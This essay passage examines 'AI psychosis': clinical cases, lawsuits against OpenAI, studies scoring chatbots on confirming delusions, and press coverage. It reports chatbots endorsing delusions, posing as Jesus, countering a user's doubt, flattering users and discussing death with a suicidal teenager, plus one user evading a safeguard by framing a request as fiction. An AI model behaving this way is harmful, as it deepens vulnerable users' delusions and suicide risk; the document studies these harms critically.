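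They also describe a 26-year-old woman, with no history of psychotic illness, who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors read the chat log and found that the chatbot had told her she was not crazy. Abesadze and colleagues note that she also had depression and anxiety, was taking a prescribed stimulant, and had used the chatbot intensely through about two sleepless nights. She needed hospital care and antipsychotic drugs. Her symptoms returned after she came off the antipsychotics and kept using the chatbot, so it is impossible to say which of the two brought them back.

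Her case shows that a person with "no history of psychosis" may already have been unwell. Many people have no diagnosis before their first episode, and some have been unwell for months without anyone noticing. But if we assume that everyone who breaks down had a hidden vulnerability, and the breakdown is the only evidence for it, no case could count against the illness view. Testing that view requires signs of vulnerability that doctors can identify before the breakdown. Halassa expects chatbots mostly to amplify latent vulnerabilities, but accepts that psychosis in previously healthy people would be something new if the reports hold up.

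Prior mental illness does not explain one case in the review by Abesadze and colleagues. A 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history followed medical misinformation from a chatbot and replaced his salt with a toxic substance, which poisoned him and caused paranoia and hallucinations. This route to psychosis is probably rare, and it differs from a delusion that grows through conversation.

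### An invented example

Arithmetic can clarify what it would mean for illness and chatbot use to act together. Suppose researchers knew how many people in each of four groups had a mental health crisis each year, and the groups were otherwise alike. The figures below are invented and show yearly crises per 100,000 people.

| | Without heavy chatbot use | With heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Without vulnerability | 1 | 2 |
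| With vulnerability | 10 | 40 |

Vulnerability alone raises the number of crises from 1 to 10, and heavy chatbot use alone raises it from 1 to 2. If the two effects added up, people with both would have 11 crises: the 1 that happens anyway, 9 from vulnerability and 1 from the chatbot. They have 40 instead, and the other 29 occur only when vulnerability and heavy use are combined.

Without the chatbot, 10 of those 40 crises would still have happened, so removing it would have prevented 30, or 75%. Removing the vulnerability instead would have prevented 38, or 95%, leaving 2. The two shares add up to 170% because 29 of the crises needed both factors. Removing either one would have prevented them, so they are counted in both shares.

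As with the almond and the nut allergy, the causes can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Illness is the larger cause in this example, but the chatbot is still necessary for 30 of the 40 crises. The relapse argument holds for the other 10 people, who would have had a crisis anyway. In a real case, nobody can tell which group a particular person belongs to.

The same invented figures can explain why reports of people with no known history keep appearing. Suppose one heavy user in twenty is vulnerable. Among 100,000 heavy users, the 5,000 vulnerable people would have 2 crises a year between them, and the other 95,000 would have 1.9. Nearly half of the crises would happen to people without the vulnerability, even though each of them runs only a twentieth of a vulnerable person's risk. Doctors who saw only the patients could easily conclude, wrongly, that vulnerability hardly mattered.

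No one has measured the actual rates for the four groups. The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers counted patients with a recorded problem, but they had no matching count of vulnerable people who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. The true rates might show a strong interaction, a weak one or none. Without them, the finding that most patients had been ill before is compatible with chatbots having had a large effect or no effect.

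### When the company has been told

If illness puts a person at greater risk, a company that has been told about the illness arguably owes that person more care. Courts have a related rule that a defendant who is liable for an injury is responsible for its full extent, even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, is making this argument against OpenAI after surviving a suicide attempt.

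So (2026), in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*, reports that Lines's complaint is the first to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people. That description comes from his lawyers, who used a similar one in Tech Justice Law's *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*. But Suzanne Adams's estate had already based a claim on a user's mental illness. Lines's lawyers also say that OpenAI denied him full and equal use of its product because of his disability.

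The allegations appear in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Lines received his diagnosis in 2024, and by that autumn he had told ChatGPT about it and his medication. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had switched on by default, stored personal details for later conversations. On 1 March 2025 he wrote that he believed he was the son of man, then that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". ChatGPT answered that doubt was part of the journey and suggested he might have a divine calling. Later that month it wrote to him as if it were Jesus and told him he was not delusional. He attempted suicide at the end of March, while still messaging ChatGPT, and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

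The same document gives some support to the view that illness is the main cause. On 10 February, nearly three weeks before the first of those replies, Lines had a manic episode on a flight and got into an altercation with the staff, and the plane diverted to Denver. His lawyers say that by then his messages had already become disjointed and unusually religious as OpenAI updated GPT-4o. They also say that he had managed his disorder with treatment until March, and had never before had such an intense episode or suicidal thoughts. The episode on the flight makes the claim about intensity hard to accept, but the claim about suicidal thoughts could still be true.

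Michael Lines's lawyers call ChatGPT "the accelerant that fueled Michael's suicide attempt". The American Spectator's columnist used almost the same word to play down chatbots' role. Both sides can accept that Lines was already ill and that the chatbot made him worse, and still disagree about what OpenAI owed him.

The lawyers mainly argue that his crisis followed a well-known pattern. They cite research in which 15% to 33% of manic episodes in people with bipolar disorder involved religious delusions, and say OpenAI should have recognised the danger when a user with that diagnosis said he was Jesus. This argument that the harm was foreseeable is stronger than one based on a general estimate of how many users are in crisis, because it concerns one identifiable user. But the lawyers would still need to show what OpenAI's systems could reasonably have done with a diagnosis stored in ChatGPT's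 memory.

If companies owe more care to users who disclose a mental illness, they might discourage users from mentioning a diagnosis, or refuse to discuss mental health with anyone who does. This could also hurt the people the duty is meant to protect, by denying them help they value. In her Techdirt article, Miers quotes a ChatGPT user who said that being able to admit to being suicidal without someone calling the police was integral to surviving a crisis. Some of the Danish patients also seemed to benefit from chatbots.

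Lines's lawyers want OpenAI to add warnings and safeguards, not exclude people like him, and say that the basic protections would have helped every user. At least one of these protections would not require OpenAI to know who is ill. In October 2025, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, Lines asked the chatbot to "speak with the I AM". It replied that it could keep him company but could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being". His lawyers say this proves that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions. That goes too far, since he was manic before the March conversations and the update may not have been ready by then. But the refusal did not depend on his diagnosis, so the same safeguard could protect people who have never told a chatbot or a doctor that they are unwell.

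## The view that the product and its maker are responsible

Lawyers suing OpenAI argue that the company chose features that make a chatbot agreeable, intimate and hard to put down, that it could have foreseen the harm to some users, and that it should be held responsible for the results. They treat later safeguards, such as ChatGPT's refusal to play a divine being, as evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer product from the start. In legal terms, they are alleging a design defect, meaning a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous, as distinct from a fault in a single unit. If GPT-4o had such a flaw, everyone who used it was exposed to it, including the great majority who came to no harm.

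### The design choices that plaintiffs blame

Tech Justice Law, which filed the complaint in Michael Lines's case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, blames GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and habit of agreeing. It says that together these features replaced the people in Lines's life with an artificial confidant.

In 2023 Lines used ChatGPT once or twice a month, mostly for meals, weightlifting and career advice. After OpenAI added memory, GPT-4o could draw on what he had told it about his health, family and beliefs. It also wrote as if it cared about him, with phrases such as "I'm not going anywhere". He began calling it "bestie" and "sister", and it replied affectionately. People tell more to someone they trust, so his attachment led him to share more, which ChatGPT could then store in memory.

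The lawyers argue that the chatbot then harmed Lines by agreeing with him. When Lines wrote that American Express had recorded his call, GPT-4o replied that large companies do this routinely. But it also asked whether institutions might be reacting to "something divine within you", and told him to watch for patterns. On 22 March 2025 Lines wrote "This is GPT manipulation", and the chatbot tried to prove that it was real. This exchange is some of the best evidence in the complaint, because the chatbot countered Lines's own doubt about the delusion.

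GPT-4o also tended to end its replies with a question that invited him to continue. His lawyers say he lost sleep and withdrew from friends and family as he used it more, and that nothing interrupted him. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the people who talk longest may get the least protection. Tech Justice Law lists similar features in the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide.

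Lines's lawyers propose a safer design in which ChatGPT would automatically end dangerous conversations, as they say it already did when requests might infringe copyright. The comparison supports their proposal less than they suggest, because a suicidal person may be worse off if the conversation stops, while someone refused a page of a novel loses little. A rule about suicide would also have missed the weeks of messages Lines sent about religion. Refusing to impersonate a divine being is a better example of a safer design, because it would have removed the replies that fed his delusion and left him free to keep talking.

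The lawyers also say OpenAI made these choices on purpose, to keep people using the product. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks of Ontario, calls his ordeal "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices", almost the same words as in the Raines' complaint. Lines's lawyers add that Altman praised the film *Her*, in which a man becomes emotionally attached to an AI. They allege that he cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4, so that it could launch a day before a Google product.

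This evidence is mixed. OpenAI's explanation, which Tech Justice Law quotes, was that it had not thought enough about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which describes an oversight. Lines's lawyers also blame updates from November 2024 and January 2025, and longer testing before the May 2024 launch could not have caught problems that OpenAI introduced later. A careless company still deserves some blame, though less than one that knowingly risks users' health for profit.

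### Three complaints from October 2026

Three more lawsuits, which Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on 16 October, apply the argument to people with different reasons for using ChatGPT.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers describe him as healthy, "with no history of mental health issues", and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) recounts the allegations. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and raised dark ideas he had not asked about. In late March he told it about his suicidal thoughts and asked whether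 he should act on them. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

These conversations took place after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o and introduced parental controls. If the allegations are true, the problem goes beyond one unusually flattering model. But the argument about dependency fits Mathias less well than it fits Lines, because Mathias's father speaks of only "a few conversations" over three months. The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. This is weak evidence, since a discussion of ancient ethics could hardly avoid those words. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT introduced the bleak ideas itself and kept discussing them with a boy who had said he was suicidal.

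The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived and are recovering. They allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Meetali Jain, the founder of Tech Justice Law, says that ChatGPT took advantage of Hill's longing to communicate with a dead loved one and of Works's wish for an authoritative source of information. Grief could plausibly make someone vulnerable, and doctors have described a similar case. But nearly every user wants reliable information, so that wish alone is unlikely to have put Works at risk, and his lawyers will need good evidence about what else was happening in his life.

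Mathias's case is one of 33 that a San Francisco judge is coordinating. In its reply to the whole group, OpenAI argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is a service and that the law on defective products therefore does not apply to it.

### Novels, games and chatbots

The moral argument against the companies doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is legally a product. In the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games. They think people use chatbots much as children play make-believe, treating something as real while knowing that it isn't. Readers do this with novels too, sometimes with terrible results. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose.

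Goethe chose every word of his novel, but once readers had it, he could not change their copies or see how they were reacting to it. Game developers can monitor players and patch a game after release. Riot Games, for instance, built software to detect abusive behaviour among players of *League of Legends*. Chatbot companies write less of the content than a novelist does, because the user and the chatbot produce it together. But they can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the product for everyone. When companion chatbots on the app Replika sexually harassed users, the app's maker reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play.

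Voinea and colleagues then apply a modest standard: a company is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent company could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. OpenAI can predict that some users will become attached to ChatGPT, even if it cannot predict which ones, and it can take steps to reduce that risk.

The philosophers add that companies deliberately make it harder to tell fiction from reality. Their chatbots remember past conversations, flatter users and simulate empathy in an interface that looks like an ordinary messaging app. A conversation with a chatbot can also go on indefinitely, without the chapter breaks and ending that give a novel's reader a chance to stop and reflect. Most people will still remember that they are talking to a chatbot, but children, teenagers and people with insecure attachments may find it harder.

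The comparison with fiction fits Sewell Setzer, who talked with a role-playing character, better than it fits the other cases. A boy who asks about Stoicism isn't role-playing, and Lines believed what he was told. The case against the companies does not depend on the comparison, because their foresight and control matter just as much when a chatbot presents itself as a source of facts.

### Whether partial control is enough

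People are often responsible for things they only partly control. A dog's owner doesn't decide when it bites, but can train it, muzzle it or keep it indoors, and deserves blame for doing none of these once it has bitten someone. The same reasoning would also apply if OpenAI replied that none of its staff wrote the messages Lines received, or knew that GPT-4o would write them. Voinea and colleagues accept that companies lack this kind of control. A California statute that Tech Justice Law cites similarly prevents a developer from defending itself in court by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

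The same example shows the limits of the argument, because an owner who took every reasonable precaution may not be to blame for a bite. Voinea and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They write in their abstract that companies are responsible "when chatbot use leads to harm", but in their conclusion they ask only whether a company took reasonable steps. Their argument supports only the narrower claim, that a company is responsible if it failed to take those steps.

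The remaining question is which steps were reasonable at the time. Companies had some warning before Adam Raine and Michael Lines were in crisis. Voinea and colleagues mention press reports from 2023 about a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot called Eliza encouraged him, and Setzer's death was in the news by October 2024. Those reports gave OpenAI good reason to test how its chatbot treated suicidal users. They gave less warning about delusions, although another case from the same period involved a man whose AI companion encouraged his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

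The argument also relies heavily on monitoring software, which Voinea and colleagues admit struggles with sarcasm, idioms and context. Another problem is that a company that encrypted its users' conversations so that it could not read them would be less able to foresee harm, and so less responsible for it, though its users would be no safer. The argument from design avoids this problem, because a company can test before release whether a model flatters people or endorses delusions, without reading anyone's messages.

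Voinea and colleagues accept that no company can eliminate harm. But if serious harm keeps recurring despite real efforts to prevent it, they think the responsible choice may be to withdraw the chatbot. That would depend on its benefits and on whether safer alternatives exist.

### Tests of whether chatbots reinforce delusions

Researchers have begun running such tests themselves. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. It uses 16 scripted conversations in which a user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion over 12 messages, and finally asks for help to act on it. The user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in half of the conversations and disguises them as ordinary requests in the other half.

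The researchers ran the conversations through eight models and used a ninth, GPT-4o mini, to score the replies. A reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it went along without taking a side, and 2 if it endorsed or developed the idea. They used a similar scale to measure help with harmful requests. They also counted how often a model suggested in the last six replies that the user seek help. The table gives the average scores for four of the models and for all eight.

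| Model | Confirmed delusions (0 to 2) | Helped with harmful requests (0 to 2) | Suggested seeking help (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| All eight models | 0.91 | 0.69 | 2.22 |

The models received the same messages and behaved very differently, which is good evidence that a company's choices matter. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also shows that OpenAI could make a model that confirmed delusions less than half as strongly, but not that it could have done so by March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both came out after Lines's suicide attempt and Adam Raine's death. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o, so the version in the test may have differed from the one Lines and Raine used.

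The models did significantly worse when the user disguised the delusion or the plan. This is worrying because Adam got past a safeguard by describing his request as fiction, and because people with delusions rarely describe them as delusions.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, used a wider range of situations. They started from 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and had GPT-5 generate 2,160 variations with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They then simulated conversations with GPT-5 and three other models. GPT-5-mini rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as making little difference. In some high-risk scenarios, certain models made things worse more than 70% of the time. However, GPT-5-mini rated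 each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed the gradual slide into agreement that the lawsuits describe.

*AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) looked for that kind of gradual change in conversations with simulated users based on old Reddit posts. Some simulated users imitated people who had often posted in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and others imitated people who had not discussed mental health. Each exchanged 34 turns with GPT-5 or with one of two much smaller models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier then estimated how closely the language in each turn resembled posts from the forums about paranoia and similar experiences.

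The scores rose steadily for simulated users with a history of such posts, and stayed level or fell for the rest. The researchers put the average increase at 233% relative to the comparison group. When they adjusted the chatbot's replies to the current score, the increase shrank substantially. This result is the most useful for the argument that the product's design is responsible, because it suggests that the replies caused part of the change.

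The study has serious limits. A language model simulated the users, and it may have exaggerated the traits it was told to imitate. Some of the forums were about daydreaming or feeling detached from reality, which are not delusions. The average also mixes GPT-5 with the two small models, so it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 performs in long conversations.

Together, these studies give good evidence that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in short, scripted conversations, but little evidence about long ones. None tested a model released after August 2025, and they measured what chatbots write, not how it affects real people's beliefs. Lines's lawyers overlook similar limits when they cite an OpenAI evaluation in which later models gave acceptable answers in only 27% of challenging mental health conversations. They infer that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical ones. But OpenAI was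 testing other models on difficult examples, so the figure cannot show how often GPT-4o failed ordinary users in distress.

### Healthy victims and ill ones

Tech Justice Law mentions Mathias Habib's good health in the first line of its account of his case. If he had no history of illness and no trouble at home, there are fewer other explanations for his death, and ChatGPT looks more likely to be the cause. In November 2025, Fortune reported on suits filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, some of which make a similar claim about previous mental health.

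This emphasis on good health seems to imply that the company is less responsible when a user has a history of illness, as OpenAI suggests when it cites Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Yet the two groups that represent Mathias's family also represent Lines, and in his case they argue that a diagnosis gave OpenAI more reason to act. Even the announcement of Mathias's case quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI's models work by "seizing on individual vulnerabilities".

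The arguments are compatible if lawyers use good health to help show that the chatbot caused the harm, and known illness to help show that the company should have seen it coming. Mathias's lawyers can therefore more easily argue that the chatbot caused the harm, but they have to explain how OpenAI could have foreseen that a healthy teenager would come to harm through philosophy. They can point to his age and to what he wrote in late March. Lines's lawyers can more easily argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the harm, because it had his diagnosis on record, but his illness could also explain the crisis.

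A history of illness may not make the chatbot a less important cause. In the invented example of vulnerability and heavy chatbot use, removing the chatbot would have prevented three quarters of the crises among vulnerable heavy users, but only half of those among other heavy users. A crisis would then be more likely to have been caused by the chatbot if the person was already ill. Nobody knows the real figures, but the simulated users in the 2026 study showed the same broad pattern, with only those who had a troubling history getting worse.

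The emphasis on health is also risky for the plaintiffs, because people hide distress. One old message about anxiety could make a "healthy" victim's case look false even if its claims about the product were all true. The emphasis is also unfair to people with mental illness, because it makes their injuries seem less wrong. Lines avoids this in a statement that So quotes, saying that "we are all vulnerable" and that illness makes us much more so. That is a better basis for the argument from design, because it doesn't require every victim to have been well.

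### Benefits, rarity and proof

Defenders of chatbots object that they help far more people than they harm. The MIT study gives this some support, since its judge found more helpful replies than harmful ones even in conversations about serious distress. But plaintiffs don't have to show that ChatGPT does more harm than good overall. Under one of California's tests, a particular design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, so a product that helps nearly everyone who uses it can still have a defect that its maker should fix.

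This reply works well against sycophancy, because endorsing a delusion helps nobody, but less well against warmth and memory, which many people value. Memory could even make a chatbot safer if the chatbot used a stored diagnosis to recognise the start of a manic episode. Lines's lawyers cite OpenAI research that linked emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to use it that way.

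Another objection is that serious harm is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Lines's lawyers put this at 800,000 people a week, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. That is still many people, and a company that knows about them has good reason to design for them. But the estimate counts everyone who showed these signs, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. The lawyers say that about 3% of American adults have bipolar disorder, so many users would show signs of mania each week whatever ChatGPT said. The estimate is therefore much better evidence that harm was foreseeable than that ChatGPT caused it.

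The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can prove what would have happened to a particular person without the chatbot. Neither simulations nor a long list of similar cases can settle this. Transcripts help more, especially where a user expressed doubt and the chatbot argued against it, as in Lines's case. Even so, his mania might have overcome his doubts without the chatbot.

If ChatGPT kept discussing death with a 15-year-old who had said he was suicidal, and OpenAI could reasonably have prevented it, the company did wrong whether or not this contributed to Mathias's death. To hold it responsible for the death as well, his family would have to show that a better response would probably have saved him.

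## How the press tells these stories, and what the label "AI psychosis" implies

Mathias Habib's family may have years to gather evidence that a better reply would have saved him. Journalists have to choose which cause to put first long before a court hears that evidence, and most people will read only the news coverage.

### What journalists blame

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon examined news coverage of people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time of using a chatbot. They searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" together with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "delusion", and screened the first 100 results for each search. An article qualified if it came from a recognised outlet, was in English or French, and described a specific person's case.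 Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases. Two people classified the contents of each article and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The search went back to November 2022, but the articles in the review date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, probably because Google News ranks recent stories higher. The review therefore covers only four months, starting shortly after the Raines sued, and misses the first reports of Sewell Setzer's death. Two thirds of the articles came from American outlets.

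The researchers classified the main cause in 61 of the articles:

| Main cause in the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| The AI system's behaviour | 45 (74%) |
| The company or its design choices | 8 (13%) |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 (10%) |
| A failure of regulation or of the platform | 2 (3%) |

This list doesn't include the user's choices or the user's illness. It's unclear from the published figures whether no journalist gave either as the main cause or the researchers had no category for them.

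Chung and colleagues had expected many journalists to claim more about causes than their evidence supported, but the journalists' wording was more careful than that. They used "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in only five. However, only four articles acknowledged an alternative explanation, while 57 did not. An article can accurately report that a boy's parents allege ChatGPT caused his death, yet give readers no other possible cause to consider.

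The evidence in the articles was narrow too. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, relatives' testimony in eight and legal documents in seven. Police or medical records were the main evidence in only one, though four others drew on several kinds of source, which may have included such records. Chat logs are excellent evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but poor evidence of how he was sleeping, whether he had stopped taking medication or what had happened at school.

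Lawsuits probably explain much of this. At least 42 of the articles mentioned one, and Chung and colleagues point out that reporters can easily build a story from a lawsuit because it has named opponents and documents to quote. The plaintiffs file the first of those documents, and OpenAI took three months to answer the Raines. The researchers recorded a company's response for 60 articles. Of these, 27 mentioned new safety measures and 17 had no comment from the company. Only four reported a denial, so readers would have learned from few of these articles that the company disputed its part in the harm.

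Lawsuits also draw attention to the worst outcomes. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles. A death was involved in 19 of the 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Chung and colleagues warn that such figures reflect what journalists covered, not the risk to users. But they also conclude that severe harm appears to be rare, which a collection of news stories can't show either.

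### Whether the people in the articles were already ill

If illness is the main cause, most of the people in these articles should have had a history of mental illness. The review can't settle whether they did, because for 47 of the 71 articles the researchers found no information or left the entry blank. In the other 24, journalists reported a history 12 times, implied one four times and wrote eight times that there was none.

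The share of people who had been ill before could be anywhere from 23% (16 out of 71), if none of the people in those 47 articles had been ill, to 89% (63 out of 71), if all of them had.

The share among the 24 articles left after excluding the 47 is 67%, but this is a reliable estimate for the full set only if journalists left out the history at random, and they probably didn't. A family's lawyers may stress good health because it helps their case, as Mathias Habib's did, while other relatives may prefer not to mention a diagnosis. Even the range from 23% to 89% assumes that the eight denials are correct, and families don't always know the person's history.

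These are also shares of articles, not of people. Suppose ten newspapers each ran an article about the same man with bipolar disorder, and ten healthy people were the subject of one article each. Half of the articles would describe someone with a history of mental illness, but only one of the eleven people would have one. Medical records are better evidence of people's psychiatric history, and most of the Vanderbilt patients had received psychiatric treatment.

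### The machine and its maker

Journalists describe causal responsibility when they write that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions, and they assign blame when they write that OpenAI released GPT-4o without enough testing. Readers who see only the first kind of statement may blame the software, even though OpenAI decides how long to test the next model.

*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, criticises a July 2025 notification in which The Wall Street Journal told subscribers that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in a moment of self-reflection. The man was Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum who had become convinced he had found a way to travel faster than light. ChatGPT had told him he was fine when he showed signs of distress, and he went into hospital several times with manic episodes. The "admission" came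 after his mother asked the chatbot to "self-report what went wrong".

The essay's main argument is that a chatbot's apology is only more text in reply to a prompt, and that presenting it as a confession hides the company's role. The word "admitted" also misleads readers about the evidence. Fidji Simo's statement to OpenAI's staff that safeguards had failed in some of the replies to Adam Raine was an admission, because she was in a position to know and could speak for the company. ChatGPT had no such knowledge of OpenAI's tests and decisions, and would probably have produced a similar account for anyone who asked in the same way.

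The Journal's reporter had found much better evidence about OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who had worked there for six years, told her that signs that sycophancy was unsafe had existed for years, but that AI companies had prioritized new models. OpenAI had also announced in April 2025 that it was rolling back features because GPT-4o had become too flattering, and Irwin's harmful conversations took place in May. This evidence about the company's conduct was in the article but not in the notification, which presented the chatbot as remorseful.

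The essay instead proposes the headline "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway", which puts too much blame on the company. The April announcement shows that OpenAI knew GPT-4o flattered people, but not that it knew the remaining version would reinforce a delusion. A fairer headline would mention both the man's delusions and the chatbot's role, for instance by saying that OpenAI's chatbot endorsed a man's delusions a month after the company tried to make it less flattering.

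Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also worry that companies could escape blame if people treat chatbots as independent agents. They add that this could lead to calls to punish the software, for example by deleting a "rogue" chatbot, which would do nothing about the people in charge of it. Language that treats AI as an agent has spread beyond journalism. Brookings, an American think tank, has found it in companies' marketing and in legislation, where lawmakers describe AI tools as "making" decisions. Some readers may also take a chatbot's confession literally. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, cite a July 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed that AI systems were already conscious.

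One experiment suggests that wording has a small effect at most. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about Dr. A.I., a fictional chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. Some read a version in which the chatbot "made an error", as a person might, and the rest read one that presented it as a tool its company had designed. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

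The AI's average was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second, and the company's was the highest in both, at 72 and 69. A more detailed statistical analysis did find that the human-like wording shifted some responsibility from the company to the AI, but the pattern depended on how much experience students had with AI. Only those with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

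However, both versions named the company and ended with families preparing to sue it. Petersen and Almor therefore didn't test what happens when a headline omits the company altogether, the practice the essay criticises most.

This criticism applies less to whole articles than to headlines. Chung and colleagues found calls for regulation in 51 of the 60 articles they could classify on this point, so most of the 45 articles that blamed the chatbot must have included such a call. New rules would apply to companies, so readers who reached that part of the article would have had some idea of who was supposed to act.

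### What "AI psychosis" covers

Like these headlines, the label "AI psychosis" presents the machine as the cause and leaves out the company. It also marks the user as mentally ill. Anyone who uses the label therefore takes a position on both the product and the person, often without good evidence about either.

In her Techdirt article, Miers calls "AI psychosis" "a media-invented label with little grounding in established clinical research". She was responding to an episode of John Oliver's television programme *Last Week Tonight*, which she thinks made chatbot users look ill and gave suicide a single explanation. One man in the episode had turned to a companion chatbot for affection while caring for his mentally ill wife. He had not lost touch with reality, since he could clearly explain that he knew the chatbot was "just code running on a server" but that its words still had a real effect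 on him.

The idea of "AI psychosis" is older than the headlines, though Miers may be right about where the name came from. In 2023, Østergaard, who led the Danish search of patients' records, asked in a psychiatric journal whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The press review only partly supports Miers's complaint that coverage makes victims look ill, since journalists reported or implied a history of illness in just 16 of the 71 articles. A headline about "AI psychosis" could create that impression even when the article mentions no such history, but Chung and colleagues did not report how often journalists used the term.

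Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the label covers too much. People apply it both to users whose existing illness has got worse and to users who seemed well before, and the cases range from someone who thinks a chatbot has put him in touch with angels to someone who has fallen in love with one. Nielsen and Osler list the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer among the best-known cases called AI psychosis, although accounts of those deaths concentrate on suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence, not delusions.

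Researchers have added to the confusion. *The Psychogenic Machine*, the 2025 study that tested chatbots with scripted delusions, defined AI psychosis so broadly that it included any psychiatric symptom that began or worsened after heavy use. Nielsen and Osler point out that this would include an anxious person who worries more and sleeps badly. A year later Au Yeung and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, limited the definition to psychotic symptoms. They also switched to "AI-associated psychosis" because that term doesn't assert a cause.

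A loose label can mislead doctors as well as readers. A patient convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these may need different treatment. A delusion about a chatbot could also come from any of several illnesses, and a doctor couldn't identify which one from the delusion's subject alone.

The label also overstates what anyone knows about causes. Nielsen and Osler write that, at its worst, it is like speaking of "job loss psychosis", as though losing a job were enough to make a person psychotic. They add that so many people use chatbots that doctors would probably be seeing far more cases if chatbots alone could cause psychosis. This second argument is weaker, because something can be a real cause and still affect very few people. It counts only against the idea that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic.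 Psychiatrists diagnose substance-induced psychosis even though a person's predisposition seems to matter there too. They can justify that name because they know much more about the effects of drugs than about those of chatbots.

Nielsen and Osler also worry about stigma. People afraid of seeming psychotic may hide their chatbot use from relatives and doctors, who might otherwise notice that something was wrong. The label can also make ordinary reactions look like symptoms. A user who grows attached to a companion chatbot is responding much as its designers intended, and we don't consider filmgoers ill when they grieve for a character. Au Yeung and colleagues add that people already describe AI faults in terms used for severe mental illness, such as "hallucinating". Neither paper offers data on these points, but someone in distress might plausibly avoid a doctor who could use such a word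 about him.

Harms other than psychosis may get too little attention as a result. Au Yeung and colleagues mention that a chatbot may confirm the distorted ideas people with eating disorders have about their weight, and that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can ask it endlessly for reassurance. They also describe a looping effect, in which a diagnosis changes how people understand themselves. Someone who has read about AI psychosis online, or heard of it from a chatbot, may start to interpret their own experiences that way, which could make later cases look more alike than they are.

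### Whether the label puts pressure on companies

Despite these objections, Nielsen and Osler see a reason to keep the term. Companies are releasing persuasive chatbots under few rules, and an alarming name gets the attention of the public and politicians. Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions", which is more accurate but would probably attract less notice.

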